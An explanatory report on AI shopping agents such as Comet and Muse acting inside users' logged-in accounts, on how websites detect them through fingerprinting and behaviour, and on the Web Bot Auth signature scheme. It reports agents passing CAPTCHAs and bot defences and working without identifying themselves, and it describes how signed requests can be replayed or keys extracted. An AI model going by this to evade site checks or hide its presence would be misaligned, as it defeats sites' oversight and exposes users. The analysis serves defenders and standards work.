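# AI agents in users' logged-in accounts and whether they must identify themselves

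## What does a website see when an agent uses someone's account?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on websites for a person (the user). The user writes an instruction such as "reorder the coffee I bought last month", and the agent reads pages, presses buttons and fills in forms until the order has gone through. The company that provides and runs the agent is the operator. Perplexity runs an agent inside its Comet browser, Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026, and OpenAI has one called dots. Much of what people want done online requires logging in to shopping accounts, mailboxes and booking systems, so agents often work inside the user's own account on a website (the site) that may have no agreement with the operator.

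A request that an agent makes inside a customer's account can look very much like a request from the customer, because of how websites keep track of who has logged in. This similarity underlies two disputes that raise the question of whether an agent must tell the site it is there. Amazon took Perplexity to court over Comet. It then blocked Meta's Muse assistant from its store, citing security, privacy and transparency concerns, as Bishop reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026).

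### From login to cookie

A browser requests each page from a website separately, and HTTP, the protocol they use, does not link one request to the next. To keep a customer signed in from page to page, a shop's website therefore needs something in every request that ties the request to the login.

A website recognises a logged-in customer by a session cookie. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in the Amazon case, describes how this works. When a customer logs in, Amazon generates a string of characters linked to that customer and sends it to the browser, which stores it. The browser sends the string back on the next visit, and Amazon recognises the customer without asking for the password again. EFF wrote in support of Perplexity, but this part of the brief is standard technical background, and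 Chrome and Firefox handle cookies the same way.

When a browser sends a session cookie, the server looks up the matching account and acts on the request without checking who or what made the browser send it. Until the session ends, a copy of the cookie will often work on another machine, which is why thieves steal cookies. A site can add checks, such as asking for the password again before a change of delivery address, but a correct password does not show who or what entered it.

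Each request also carries a user-agent string, a line of text in which the software names itself, and the network address to which the server sends its reply. ("User agent" is the web's old term for a browser and has nothing to do with AI.) Chrome's string contains the words Mozilla, AppleWebKit, Chrome and Safari, because browser makers kept adding each other's names so that older websites would serve them the same pages. Any software can send any string. The network address usually points to an internet provider, a mobile network or a data centre, and to a rough location. Even *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft on browsers' duties to their users from the web standards body W3C, treats disclosing a stable address as currently unavoidable.

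A site can also place scripts in its pages that report behaviour such as mouse movements, typing speed and how long a page stays open before the first click.

### When the customer clicks

When a customer signed in to an online shop clicks "add to basket" on a kettle, the browser sends a request containing the product's number, the session cookie and Chrome's user-agent string. The request comes from the IP address of the customer's home connection. The server then adds the kettle to that account's basket. At checkout, the browser sends similar requests to confirm the delivery address and a card the shop already has on file. Scripts in the page may also record that the pointer wandered and that the customer paused for a long time over the reviews.

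The shop sees an account, a browser that identifies itself as Chrome, and a connection that the account has used before. It cannot tell whether the account holder, a spouse or a child is at the keyboard, or whether anyone read the returns policy. Online shops have always assumed that whoever holds the cookie is the customer or someone the customer trusts, and they are mostly right.

### When a local agent clicks

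A local agent acts through a browser on the user's device. Comet is the best-documented example because the litigation put details of how it works on record. EFF divides it into three components: an ordinary web browser on the user's computer, an AI feature called the Assistant that works only inside that browser, and Perplexity's AI systems on its own servers. Only the browser communicates with Amazon.

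The Ninth Circuit, the US federal appeals court that heard the case, described the loop between these parts in a passage that WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, quotes. When the user asks for an item on Amazon.com, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser view and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on how to navigate the site. For the kettle, one turn of the loop would run roughly as follows:

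1. The browser shows the product page, and the Assistant sends a screenshot of it to Perplexity.
2. The model on Perplexity's servers works out the next step and returns an instruction, such as to press "add to basket".
3. The Assistant presses the button in the browser.
4. The browser sends Amazon the request that a human click on the same button would have produced.
5. Amazon returns a new page, and the Assistant takes another screenshot.

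The court also observed that the Assistant cannot work wholly on its own because it depends on the user's direction and on Perplexity's instructions, in a passage that appears in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026). Nothing Amazon receives shows this dependence. Amazon receives the cookie it issued at login, and the network address is the customer's usual one. The cookie and password are stored on the user's device, and according to EFF the password never goes to Perplexity.

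The user-agent string is no more helpful. According to the technical blog Educated Guesswork, one of Amazon's complaints in the lawsuit was that Comet advertises itself as Chrome. The two browsers are also alike in other ways because both are built on Chromium, an open-source codebase. In *Detecting Chrome vs Chromium-Based Browsers in Extensions (Comet, Atlas, etc)*, Tamar Y (2026) asked other developers how a browser extension could tell Comet from the official Chrome, because basic checks of the browser's features had shown too little difference. One reply guessed that missing video codecs and copy-protection software might distinguish them. This is one developer's experience with extensions rather than websites, but it suggests how closely these browsers resemble each other.

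A user-agent string that read "Comet" would identify the browser to Amazon but would not show which clicks came from a person, because people also use Comet by hand. Within a single session, a user might log in, browse for ten minutes, leave the checkout to the Assistant and then take over again to change the delivery date.

Amazon also cannot see the screenshots sent to Perplexity, because they travel from the user's computer without passing through Amazon's servers. EFF says that Comet reaches private details such as past purchases only when they appear on a page that the user, or the Assistant on the user's instruction, has opened in the browser. When such a page opens, Amazon has served it to what looks like its customer and cannot tell whether a screenshot then went to another company. Amazon can distinguish the Assistant from the customer only by behaviour on the page, such as the timing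 of clicks, the path of the pointer, and the lack of a pause to read reviews.

### When a hosted agent clicks

A hosted agent, such as Meta's Muse, acts through a browser or computer in the operator's cloud. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's Muse has its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software inside a data centre) with its own browser. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that the user can watch that browser at work and that Muse continues longer tasks after the user has closed the app.

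Muse can connect directly to some email, calendar and shopping services. Where a service has no public API (an interface for other companies' programs), Muse can use the browser instead, with the user supplying the login, according to the technology site tbreak. This makes a large difference to disclosure, because a service that offers an API for customers' accounts normally registers each company that connects to it and so knows which operator is connecting. Logging in through a shop's login page involves no such registration.

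Suppose the kettle shop has no API. The browser in Meta's cloud opens the login page and fills in the user's credentials from secure storage. Meta says Muse can use these credentials, including passwords the user types into the browser, without seeing them. The shop accepts the password and issues a session cookie as usual, but the cookie goes to a machine in Meta's data centre. Later requests carry that cookie and the cloud browser's user-agent string. They come from the cloud's network address rather than from the customer's home, unless the operator routes its traffic through another network.

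Payment can look different as well. Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number so that the shop never receives the customer's real card details. The shop then sees the right account, but with a new card number and a computer and network that the account has not used before, much as it could if a thief had stolen the password. Muse may not always pay this way, since PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* mentions an independent inspection of Muse's code that found three separate checkout paths.

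A shop that receives an order from Meta's agent Muse cannot check that the customer approved it, even if they did so a minute earlier. Muse asks the user before it makes a purchase, and a separate program, Sentinel, sits between Muse and the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel compares each outgoing action with the policies that authorise it and asks the user to approve the action if no policy fits. Muse also keeps a full audit trail. These are Meta's descriptions of its own product, but even if every control works as described, the approval and the audit trail are there for the user, not the shop.

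Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) treats this as a general problem with hosted agents, in which servers see an intermediary where they used to see a user. Cloudflare sells traffic-filtering services to websites and argues from their side. Rijo (2026) sets out its reasoning in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Sites could block earlier intermediaries, such as VPNs and cloud browsers, and ask visitors to switch them off, but this stops being practical once most traffic comes from agents. The site then "loses direct information about the User". That is a fair description when the visitor has not logged in. The site loses less when the agent is using a customer's account, because it can still see the name, address and order history, even though it no longer sees the customer's device or home connection.

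### Software, operator, user

An agent could tell a website that it is software, which operator runs it, and which user it acts for. The site can know any of these facts without the others. Google's agent, for example, identifies itself as Google-Agent in its user-agent string, and Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that some of its requests also carry a cryptographic signature. A site that receives such a request learns that Google's software sent it, but learns nothing about the user without a login.

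When Comet's Assistant or Muse works inside a customer's account, the cookie identifies the user, but nothing else in the session has to reveal the software or the company behind it. If a site objects to anonymous automation and the operator replies that the customer has logged in under a real name, both may be right, because the site is referring to the software and the operator is referring to the customer.

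The cookie identifies the account but doesn't show who is using it, since a stolen cookie works just as well. Nothing in the session shows that the user gave the agent this task, either. An agent that doesn't identify itself can still expose its user's private information. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) ran 15 measurements on eight browser agents and found 30 vulnerabilities, ranging from disabled privacy features to agents entering sensitive personal information into form fields. A site may therefore learn more about a customer from an agent than it would have learned from the customer directly, without learning that an agent is involved.

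### Why robots.txt does not help

Websites have long been able to give automated visitors instructions in a plain text file called robots.txt, placed at a fixed address (example.com/robots.txt). The file lists programs by name and the pages each should leave alone. A site can use the line `User-agent: ChatGPT-User`, followed by `Disallow: /`, to ask the OpenAI program of that name to stay off the whole site. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that Amazon's robots.txt now includes such requests for ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information to answer people's questions, and OAI-SearchBot, which gathers pages for OpenAI's search engine.

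A robots.txt file works only if programs fetch it, find the rules that apply to them, and comply. Amazon says its crawlers look for the file on each host they visit and follow the rules there. EMARKETER points out that the rules are not legally binding, so a bot can ignore them. Some operators reserve the right to do so. Meta, for example, says that its Meta-ExternalFetcher, which opens links at a user's request and helps AI navigate websites, may bypass robots.txt. That program still sends its name, so a site can find it in the server logs and refuse its requests directly.

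Amazon fell back on its conditions of use partly because Muse had no name to list in robots.txt, according to Manic (2026) in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. The bot-detection company Arkose Labs also treats Muse as an agent that does not identify itself. Its *Our response to the OpenAI-led open letter on cyber defense* describes three reasons Muse gave when the writer asked for an explanation, but a chatbot's account of its own design is poor evidence of why Meta built it that way.

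The robots.txt format has a catch-all, `User-agent: *`, for every program that the file does not list by name. It cannot single out one agent, and it works only on software that reads the file. Ordinary browsers do not read it, since robots.txt was meant for crawlers that collect pages in bulk, and an agent that works through a browser has no technical need to read it either. A site could also have its servers refuse the user-agent string that the agent sends, but if that string is Chrome's, the site would block every customer who uses Chrome.

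## Can a website detect an agent that does not identify itself?

Under test conditions, a website can usually detect such an agent if it records how visitors type, scroll and move the pointer. In 2026, several research groups sent agents and people to websites built for the purpose and trained classifiers (programs that learn categories from labelled examples) to tell them apart. The best classifiers made almost no mistakes. Detection is harder for a real shop because most of its visitors are people, so even a low error rate means mistaking many of them for agents.

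The researchers relied mainly on two kinds of evidence. A browser fingerprint combines traits of the browser and the device, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. A behavioural fingerprint describes how the visitor acts on the page, such as typing rhythm, scroll length and the pointer's path.

### Seven agents and 56 students

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence directly. They built a test site that recorded each visit, and they gave every visitor a separate copy at a random address so they knew which agent or person had left each record. Five of the seven agents they tested were commercial products: Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open source. ChatGPT Agent and Manus ran in their operators'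 clouds, and the rest ran on the researchers' own computers.

Each agent made 1,000 runs, split evenly among three tasks: booking a flight through a long form with date pickers and menus; searching a shop, filtering the results and putting an item in the basket; and finding a forum thread, reading it and writing a long reply. The researchers also recruited 56 undergraduates, who did the same tasks on their own computers and produced 546 sessions. Scripts in the pages recorded enough data to calculate 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones.

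The classifier then labelled each session as coming from a person or from a specific one of the seven agents. Wang and colleagues scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier finds most of the sessions in a category and seldom puts other sessions there. It scored 0.82 on browser traits, 0.999 on behaviour and 1.0 on both together.

Browser traits did worse because several agents shared them. Atlas, Claude and Browser Use all ran in Chromium-based browsers on the same Mac and produced identical fingerprints, so the classifier mixed them up. A browser fingerprint describes the browser and the computer, not their operator. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students used their own computers, and Wang and colleagues warn that such overlaps may well occur in practice. For example, a local agent in a customer's logged-in browser has the customer's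 own browser traits. Comet stood out slightly because of its fonts, but these identify only the browser, as an honest user-agent string does.

Behaviour distinguished the agents from the students much better. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved continuously across the page. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole passages of text. Manus, Skyvern and Browser Use pressed individual keys only thousandths of a second apart, while the students typed far more slowly and unevenly. All the agents scrolled in jumps.

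These differences seem to come from the software that operates the browser rather than from the AI model behind it. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) designed some measurements to pick up pauses while the model reasons, but they could still detect every agent without any of those measurements.

### Evidence from the connection

A site has some evidence before the visitor interacts with the page. When a browser opens an encrypted connection using the TLS protocol, it first sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. Each request then carries HTTP headers, short fields that include the user-agent string and usually the preferred language. The site can also measure the time between requests. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) extracted features from each of these layers and fed them, along with behaviour on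 the page, to a classifier made of many decision trees.

In one study, six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern) each went through the same seven pages 30 times. Thirty people also went through the pages on the researchers' laptop, and three conventional web crawlers made 30 visits each. The pages contained small puzzles. On one, a button appeared only when the pointer rested on a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use pressed it. On another, a confirmation arrived after a delay, and the other four agents skipped that page in every run.

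The classifier identified every agent and person correctly from behaviour alone. It was less accurate when using a single network layer, at 77% for TLS, 82% for headers and 86% for timing. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT connected in such similar ways that the classifier never identified a Gemini session from TLS or headers alone.

The network layers make up for this by being available early. After three requests, when there was little behaviour to analyse, the combined classifier had an F1 above 0.6. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect. Their combined classifier levelled off after about one minute, while the one that used only behaviour needed about three. Most of their agents finished a task within three minutes, so a shop that relied on behaviour alone might not be sure whether a customer was an agent until the order had gone through.

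How easily a website can detect an agent also depends on where the agent runs. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents and several older automation tools to test sites with different defences, visited the sites by hand for comparison, and analysed 1,383 visits. Agents hosted on an operator's cloud machines were the easiest to recognise, because those machines tend to resemble one another. ChatGPT Agent's TLS message was enough to identify it every time. Local agents shared most of their connection traits with ordinary browsers on the same computer and were much harder to recognise.

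The table gives the F1 scores from the three studies. A dash means the study did not test that evidence separately. Each study classified a different set of visitors, so the scores are more comparable within a column than across columns.

| Evidence | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | – | – | 0.54 |
| Timing of requests | – | 0.85 | – |
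| TLS | – | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| HTTP headers | – | 0.79 | – |
| Browser traits | 0.82 | – | 0.93 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 1.00 | – |
| All combined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Fayolle and colleagues found browser traits more useful for detecting agents than Wang and colleagues did. They tested different agents, some of which had unusual settings that a website could see. But their human visits all came from two of their own Linux computers, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise those computers. Kang and colleagues checked their own data for this problem by removing features that could reveal the machine or the network, and the TLS score for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Several of their agents also used a browser without a visible window, which shows in the headers in a way that a customer's everyday browser would not.

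### How existing defences did

The tools that websites can already switch on did much worse. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and tested their seven agents again. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. It lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so it probably recognised the agent because Manus identifies itself. The other six completed their tasks, even though Cloudflare stopped some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products.

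The open-source agent OpenClaw and one version of Claude for Chrome got past every defence on Fayolle and colleagues' test sites. The defences included Cloudflare's free tools and two CAPTCHAs, tests meant to let people through and keep machines out.

Detectors may miss agents partly because most sort visitors into only people and bots, and were trained on bots from before agents existed. Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors on human sessions and simulated conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome. Three of the detectors each classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human, while the fourth classified them all as bots. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category and trained classifiers on examples of it, every classifier recognised every agent.

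That suggests a fairly easy improvement, though the comparison was uneven. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while Claude was filling in forms and reading pages. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the test without the task-dependent measurements and still detected every agent. This addresses much of the concern about the different tasks, but the human sample was still narrow.

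### From the test site to a live shop

All these classifiers chose from a fixed list of visitors. A live site also gets visits from agents that are not on the list, and from known agents that have recently changed. Such changes can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) used clicks, scrolls, key presses and timing on Wikipedia and Amazon to identify which of 14 AI models was driving an agent, with F1 scores of up to 0.96. When they changed the harness, the software that turns a model's decisions into actions in the browser, a classifier trained on the old harness did hardly better than chance. Training on both harnesses raised the scores to between 0.74 and 0.81.

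Models missing from the training data were also difficult to classify. Most scored above 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the model that had been easiest to identify when it was in the training data scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. Telling one model from another is a finer distinction than telling an agent from a person, so these results probably overstate the difficulty for a shop that only wants to know whether a visitor is software. But they show that a detector needs new examples whenever operators change their products.

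A new task can also make detection less reliable. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third. Using behaviour alone, its score dropped from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on which task they left out of training. With browser traits added, the score stayed above 0.93, but the training data included the same computers, and a shop cannot count on having seen a new customer's computer before.

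Wang and colleagues found that their seven agents did not actively try to hide, and they expect detection to become harder if future agents imitate people more closely. Detection is therefore likely to be most reliable against operators who are not trying to avoid it, the same operators who might agree to sign their agents' requests instead.

In all of these experiments, either an agent or a person controlled each session. In a logged-in account, a customer and an agent can share a session, and a detector that averages over the whole session could then label it as human or agent.

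The biggest gap in the evidence is the small number of people tested. As a rule of thumb, if a test on *n* independent cases produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). Kang and colleagues tested 30 people, which gives an upper limit of about 10%. Wang and colleagues tested on roughly a fifth of their 546 human sessions, or about 109, which gives just under 3%. Even that limit is optimistic, because the sessions came from only 56 students, all at one university.

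### When most visitors are people

The harm from a 1% error rate depends on how rare agents are, as an example with assumed figures shows.

Suppose a shop has 100,000 logged-in sessions, and agents account for 2% of them. Its detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It flags 1,900 of the 2,000 agent sessions and misses the other 100. It also flags 980 of the 98,000 human sessions, so people account for 34% of the 2,880 flagged sessions.

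In general, if *p* is the share of agents, *d* the share of agents that the detector catches and *f* the share of people it wrongly flags, the human share of all flagged sessions is:

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

The next table varies the assumptions, still with 100,000 sessions and a detector that catches 95% of agents.

| Assumed share of agents | Assumed share of people wrongly flagged | Agents flagged | People flagged | Human share of those flagged |
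|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 1,900 | 980 | 34% |
| 2% | 3% | 1,900 | 2,940 | 61% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 1,900 | 98 | 5% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 190 | 998 | 84% |
| 10% | 1% | 9,500 | 900 | 9% |

A shop cannot tell from the studies so far which of the first three rows applies to it, because the studies' human samples are too small to distinguish an error rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, or even 3%. It could find out by running a detector silently on its own traffic, but it would need an independent way to know which sessions were human.

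The shop can also make its detector stricter about what counts as an agent, so that it flags fewer people but misses more agents. How strict it should be depends on what happens to a flagged session. Asking 980 customers to complete an extra confirmation step is a nuisance, but cancelling their orders or locking their accounts would be hard to justify.

### Who is wrongly flagged

False alarms are likely to fall repeatedly on the same people, because someone whose ordinary way of using a computer resembles an agent's will look like one on every visit. If false alarms fell at random, a customer who logged in once a week would have about a 41% chance of at least one in a year at the assumed 1% rate.

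Several of the signals that revealed the agents also occur among people who use assistive technology. People who rely on a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, usually navigate by keyboard and may leave no pointer track. Dictation software can enter a whole sentence into a field at once. Password managers and ordinary pasting also enter text all at once, so this signal occurs well beyond disabled users. None of the studies gives a separate error rate for any of these groups. Choudhary and colleagues used mouse tracks from visual puzzles as their human data, which would include few screen reader users.

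Unusual browser settings can also cause false alarms. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) tested a detector that looks for combinations of browser traits that should not occur together on a real device. It rarely flagged real users by mistake, but some privacy tools could trigger false alarms. Friendly Captcha reports in *Cloudflare Turnstile Accessibility* that screen reader extensions and strict privacy settings are among the signals that can trap a visitor in repeated checks by Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for the CAPTCHA. Friendly Captcha sells a competing product, so its account needs some caution, but the mechanism is plausible.

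A common remedy is to give flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them, as *FP-Inconsistent* recommends. This is a small delay for many people, but screen reader users in a 2023–24 survey by the accessibility group WebAIM named CAPTCHAs as the most problematic item on the web, according to Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025). Some of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested also solved the CAPTCHA themselves, so a shop that uses one as its fallback could admit the agent and turn away a blind customer. Many blind customers would find a code sent to their phone easier, but it would confirm only that the account holder was reachable, not who was operating the browser.

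### The privacy cost

To detect agents by their behaviour, a site must also monitor humans, because it does not yet know which visitors are agents. In the example above, the shop monitors 98,000 human sessions to find 2,000 agents. Some sites already monitor visitors this way. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025), which compared real browsing sessions with automated visits, found bot-detection scripts that track users' interactions before the site fingerprints their browsers.

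Records of behaviour can also identify people. *Rethinking Fingerprinting* (Crichton, Cranor and Christin, 2025) studied the use of behaviour to track people over long periods, when deleted cookies and reassigned network addresses would normally interrupt tracking. The study covered more than 150,000 users over two years. According to Kang and colleagues' summary, a user lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new browsing session.

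The shop already knows who a logged-in customer is. Detection also gives it a record of how that person types and moves, which it could use to recognise them after they log out. An outside company that runs detection for many sites could in principle recognise the same person across all of them.

Such records may also reveal a disability, because screen readers and dictation programs leave traces that set their users apart. Companies already collect such data for other purposes. Princeton CITP (2026), a university centre for technology policy, reports that the advertising company AppLovin gathers details of a device's accessibility features through software inside mobile apps.

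Model identification poses a different risk to people who use agents, because a hostile site that identifies the visiting model can choose an attack that works on it. Lugoloobi and colleagues studied model identification as a security problem for this reason.

A site can better protect its human visitors' privacy by recording less. Choudhary and colleagues found that two behavioural measurements were enough to catch every agent in their data with very few false alarms, and five were enough to separate people, agents and conventional bots almost perfectly. These results come from one laboratory and one type of automation software, but they suggest that a shop could calculate a few summary numbers during the session and delete the raw record of keystrokes and pointer movements when the session ends.

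## How can an agent prove which company runs it?

An operator can let websites recognise its agent by signing the agent's requests cryptographically. The leading method is Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard that OpenAI uses and that Google and Meta are trying out. It suits hosted agents because the signing key can stay on the operator's servers. Signing is harder for local agents such as Comet because they would need a key, or access to one, on the user's computer.

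### Why names and address lists prove little

A user-agent string is weak evidence of who runs an agent, since a thief's script can send the name Google-Agent as easily as Google's own software can. Meunier and Major (2026) also point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the draft standard for Web Bot Auth, that an operator who would like sites to recognise its Chromium-based agent may still want the agent to send Chromium's string so that pages display properly.

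A network address is harder to fake, because the site sends its reply there. Some operators therefore publish lists of the addresses their software uses. At the end of October 2026, checking these addresses was still the only method Meta described in its documentation for web crawlers, as Rijo reported in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (2026). But many operators rent servers from cloud companies. The address then belongs to the cloud company, another customer may have used it last month, and little besides the operator's own word connects it to the operator. Buying dedicated addresses is expensive. An operator that rents and later has to change addresses loses any reputation it had built with sites, as Nottingham explains in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (2026). Address lists also can't identify the company behind a local agent, because the agent's requests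 come from the user's home.

A password shared between the operator and each site would be better proof, but the operator would have to arrange one with every site its users might visit.

### How Web Bot Auth works

The operator first generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. Software that holds the private key can sign a piece of text. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the text since, but cannot produce new signatures. The operator publishes the public key in a file on its own domain, at the fixed path `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. Sites download this key directory over an encrypted connection, which assures them that it comes from whoever controls the domain.

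Suppose a hosted agent puts a kettle in a customer's basket at shop.example, and its operator owns the domain agent.example. The signed request might look like this, with dots in place of the longer values:

```
POST /basket/add HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 ... Chrome/...
Cookie: session=8f3a...
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
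    "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796119200;
    expires=1796119500;keyid="k7Qd...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mT4x...:

product=kettle-17
```

- The `POST` and `Host` lines ask the shop's server to add something to a basket.
- `User-Agent` and `Cookie` are the same as they would be without a signature.
- `Signature-Agent` gives the domain where the operator publishes its keys. The label `sig1` links the three signature headers, because one request can carry several signatures.
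- `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers: the shop's domain (`@authority`), the method (`POST`), the path (`/basket/add`) and the `Signature-Agent` header. The two times count seconds since the start of 1970. This signature is valid from 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 and expires five minutes later. The `keyid` is a hash of the public key, which helps the shop find the right key in the directory, and the tag marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
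- `Signature` contains the signature itself.
- The last line is the body of the request, with the product's number.

To produce the signature, the agent's software first writes out the covered values in order:

```
"@authority": shop.example
"@method": POST
"@path": /basket/add
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://agent.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "@method" ...);created=1796119200;...
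```

The agent signs this text with the private key but does not send the text. The shop rebuilds the text from the request it receives. If someone has changed the request's path along the way, the rebuilt text is different and the signature check fails.

The shop's check has four steps:

1. It reads the three headers and confirms that the signature has not expired.
2. It looks for the key in its stored copy of agent.example's directory, or downloads the directory if it has no copy.
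3. It rebuilds the text and checks the signature against the public key.
4. It applies its own policy for agent.example, which might be to allow the request, slow it down or refuse it.

The second step can fail if a shop looks up keys only by their hash. The shop could store a key from a fraudster's domain and later receive a request that the fraudster signed with that key but labelled agent.example. The signature would pass, and the shop would blame or trust the wrong company. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up each key together with the address where it was published.

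If the shop cannot reach the directory, it cannot tell whether the signature is valid. Meunier and Major advise treating such a request as unverified, a separate category from requests whose signatures pass or fail the check.

Operators should also change their keys from time to time. To do so, an operator adds the new key to the directory, leaves the old one there until it expires and then removes it. Sites attach an agent's reputation to the directory's address, so the reputation survives the change. The draft offers only this same procedure for revoking a stolen key. Sites with a stored copy of the directory go on accepting the stolen key until they refresh their copy, which could take a day with the storage time in the draft's sample directory.

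Real requests look much like the kettle example. The fraud-detection company Castle sent OpenAI's agent to a test page in August 2025 and published the signed request it received in *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*. The request named chatgpt.com as the signer. Its signature covered the domain, method, path and `Signature-Agent` header, and expired after an hour. The request's user-agent string still began with "Mozilla/5.0".

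### Copying a signed request

Someone who copies a signed request may be able to send it again, because the request contains everything the signature covers, as Hoyland and Patton explain in *Replay attacks on HTTP Signatures*. Encryption keeps most outsiders from seeing the request, and a signature that covers the domain shop.example won't work at any other shop. But a copy could still leak from the shop's logs, a company that handles the shop's traffic, or malicious software on the machine where the agent runs.

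How the thief can use the copy depends on which parts the operator chose to sign. The table applies only to a signature that has not expired.

| Parts of the request signed | What someone with a copy could do |
|---|---|
| The shop's domain only | Send any request to that shop |
| Domain, method and path | Put a different product in the basket |
| Method, full web address and a digest of the body | Send the same request again |

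The digest in the last row is a hash of the request's body, which the agent sends in an extra header and signs. Meunier and Major leave it optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body. When an agent buys something, the body often contains the most important details, such as the product or the delivery address.

The draft requires at least the first row of the table and the `Signature-Agent` header. Cloudflare's instructions for operators, *Web Bot Auth*, likewise recommend signing at least the domain. Short expiry times limit the damage, and Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours. An agent can also include a number used only once so that the shop can reject repeats. This works only if all the shop's servers share a record of the numbers they have received.

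None of the rows covers the session cookie. A thief who had broken into another customer's account could attach the copied headers to requests in that account, and the shop would see a valid signature from a familiar operator. Operators are allowed to sign additional headers, so they could prevent this by signing the cookie too.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at agent.example signed the listed parts of the request. The shop can identify the company only if it already knows who owns the domain. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. If shops block that domain, the fraudster can register another.

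The signature also doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that the request is authorised. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares this to knowing who is knocking without knowing whether to open the door. The signature doesn't identify the user either, or show that the account holder asked for a kettle. Showing this requires some form of delegation, which Meunier and Major leave to other standards.

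The company that signs a request may not be the one that users would name as the agent's operator. Some operators rent browsers from other companies, and those companies can sign the requests. Cloudflare offers such a service, Browser Run, which its directory labels an "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what the browser does. A signature from a rented browser identifies the company whose machine sent the request but may not identify the company whose AI model chose the product. The draft allows both companies to sign. In one of its examples, an agent signs a request and a remote browser adds a second signature that covers the agent's. The second signature shows that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

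The draft lets operators choose whether to sign and lets sites treat signed and unsigned requests as they like. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is no evidence that the sender is automated, human or evasive. This follows because most requests on the web are unsigned. A shop can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, but doing this to everyone would lock out its customers, nearly all of whom use browsers that don't sign. Web Bot Auth therefore helps a site recognise operators that want to be recognised, but the site still has to rely on fingerprinting for the rest.

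### Why local agents are harder

A local agent's requests leave from the browser on the user's computer, so that browser has to attach the signature. A Chrome extension can do this, as shown in the demonstration that accompanied Meunier's (2025) announcement of the first drafts. The hard part is keeping the private key secret on a machine that the operator does not control.

If Perplexity put the same key in every copy of Comet, anyone could install the browser, extract the key and use it to sign requests from a different program. Perplexity could remove the key from its directory, but every legitimate copy of Comet would then need a new one, and the same person could extract that too.

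If each copy of the browser had its own key, a stolen key would affect only that copy. But Perplexity would have to publish an enormous number of public keys, and Meunier and Major advise sites to cap the number they accept from one directory. Each key would also identify one person's browser. Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to individuals because sites could use them for tracking. A shop can already identify a logged-in customer, but the key would let other sites recognise the same person without a login.

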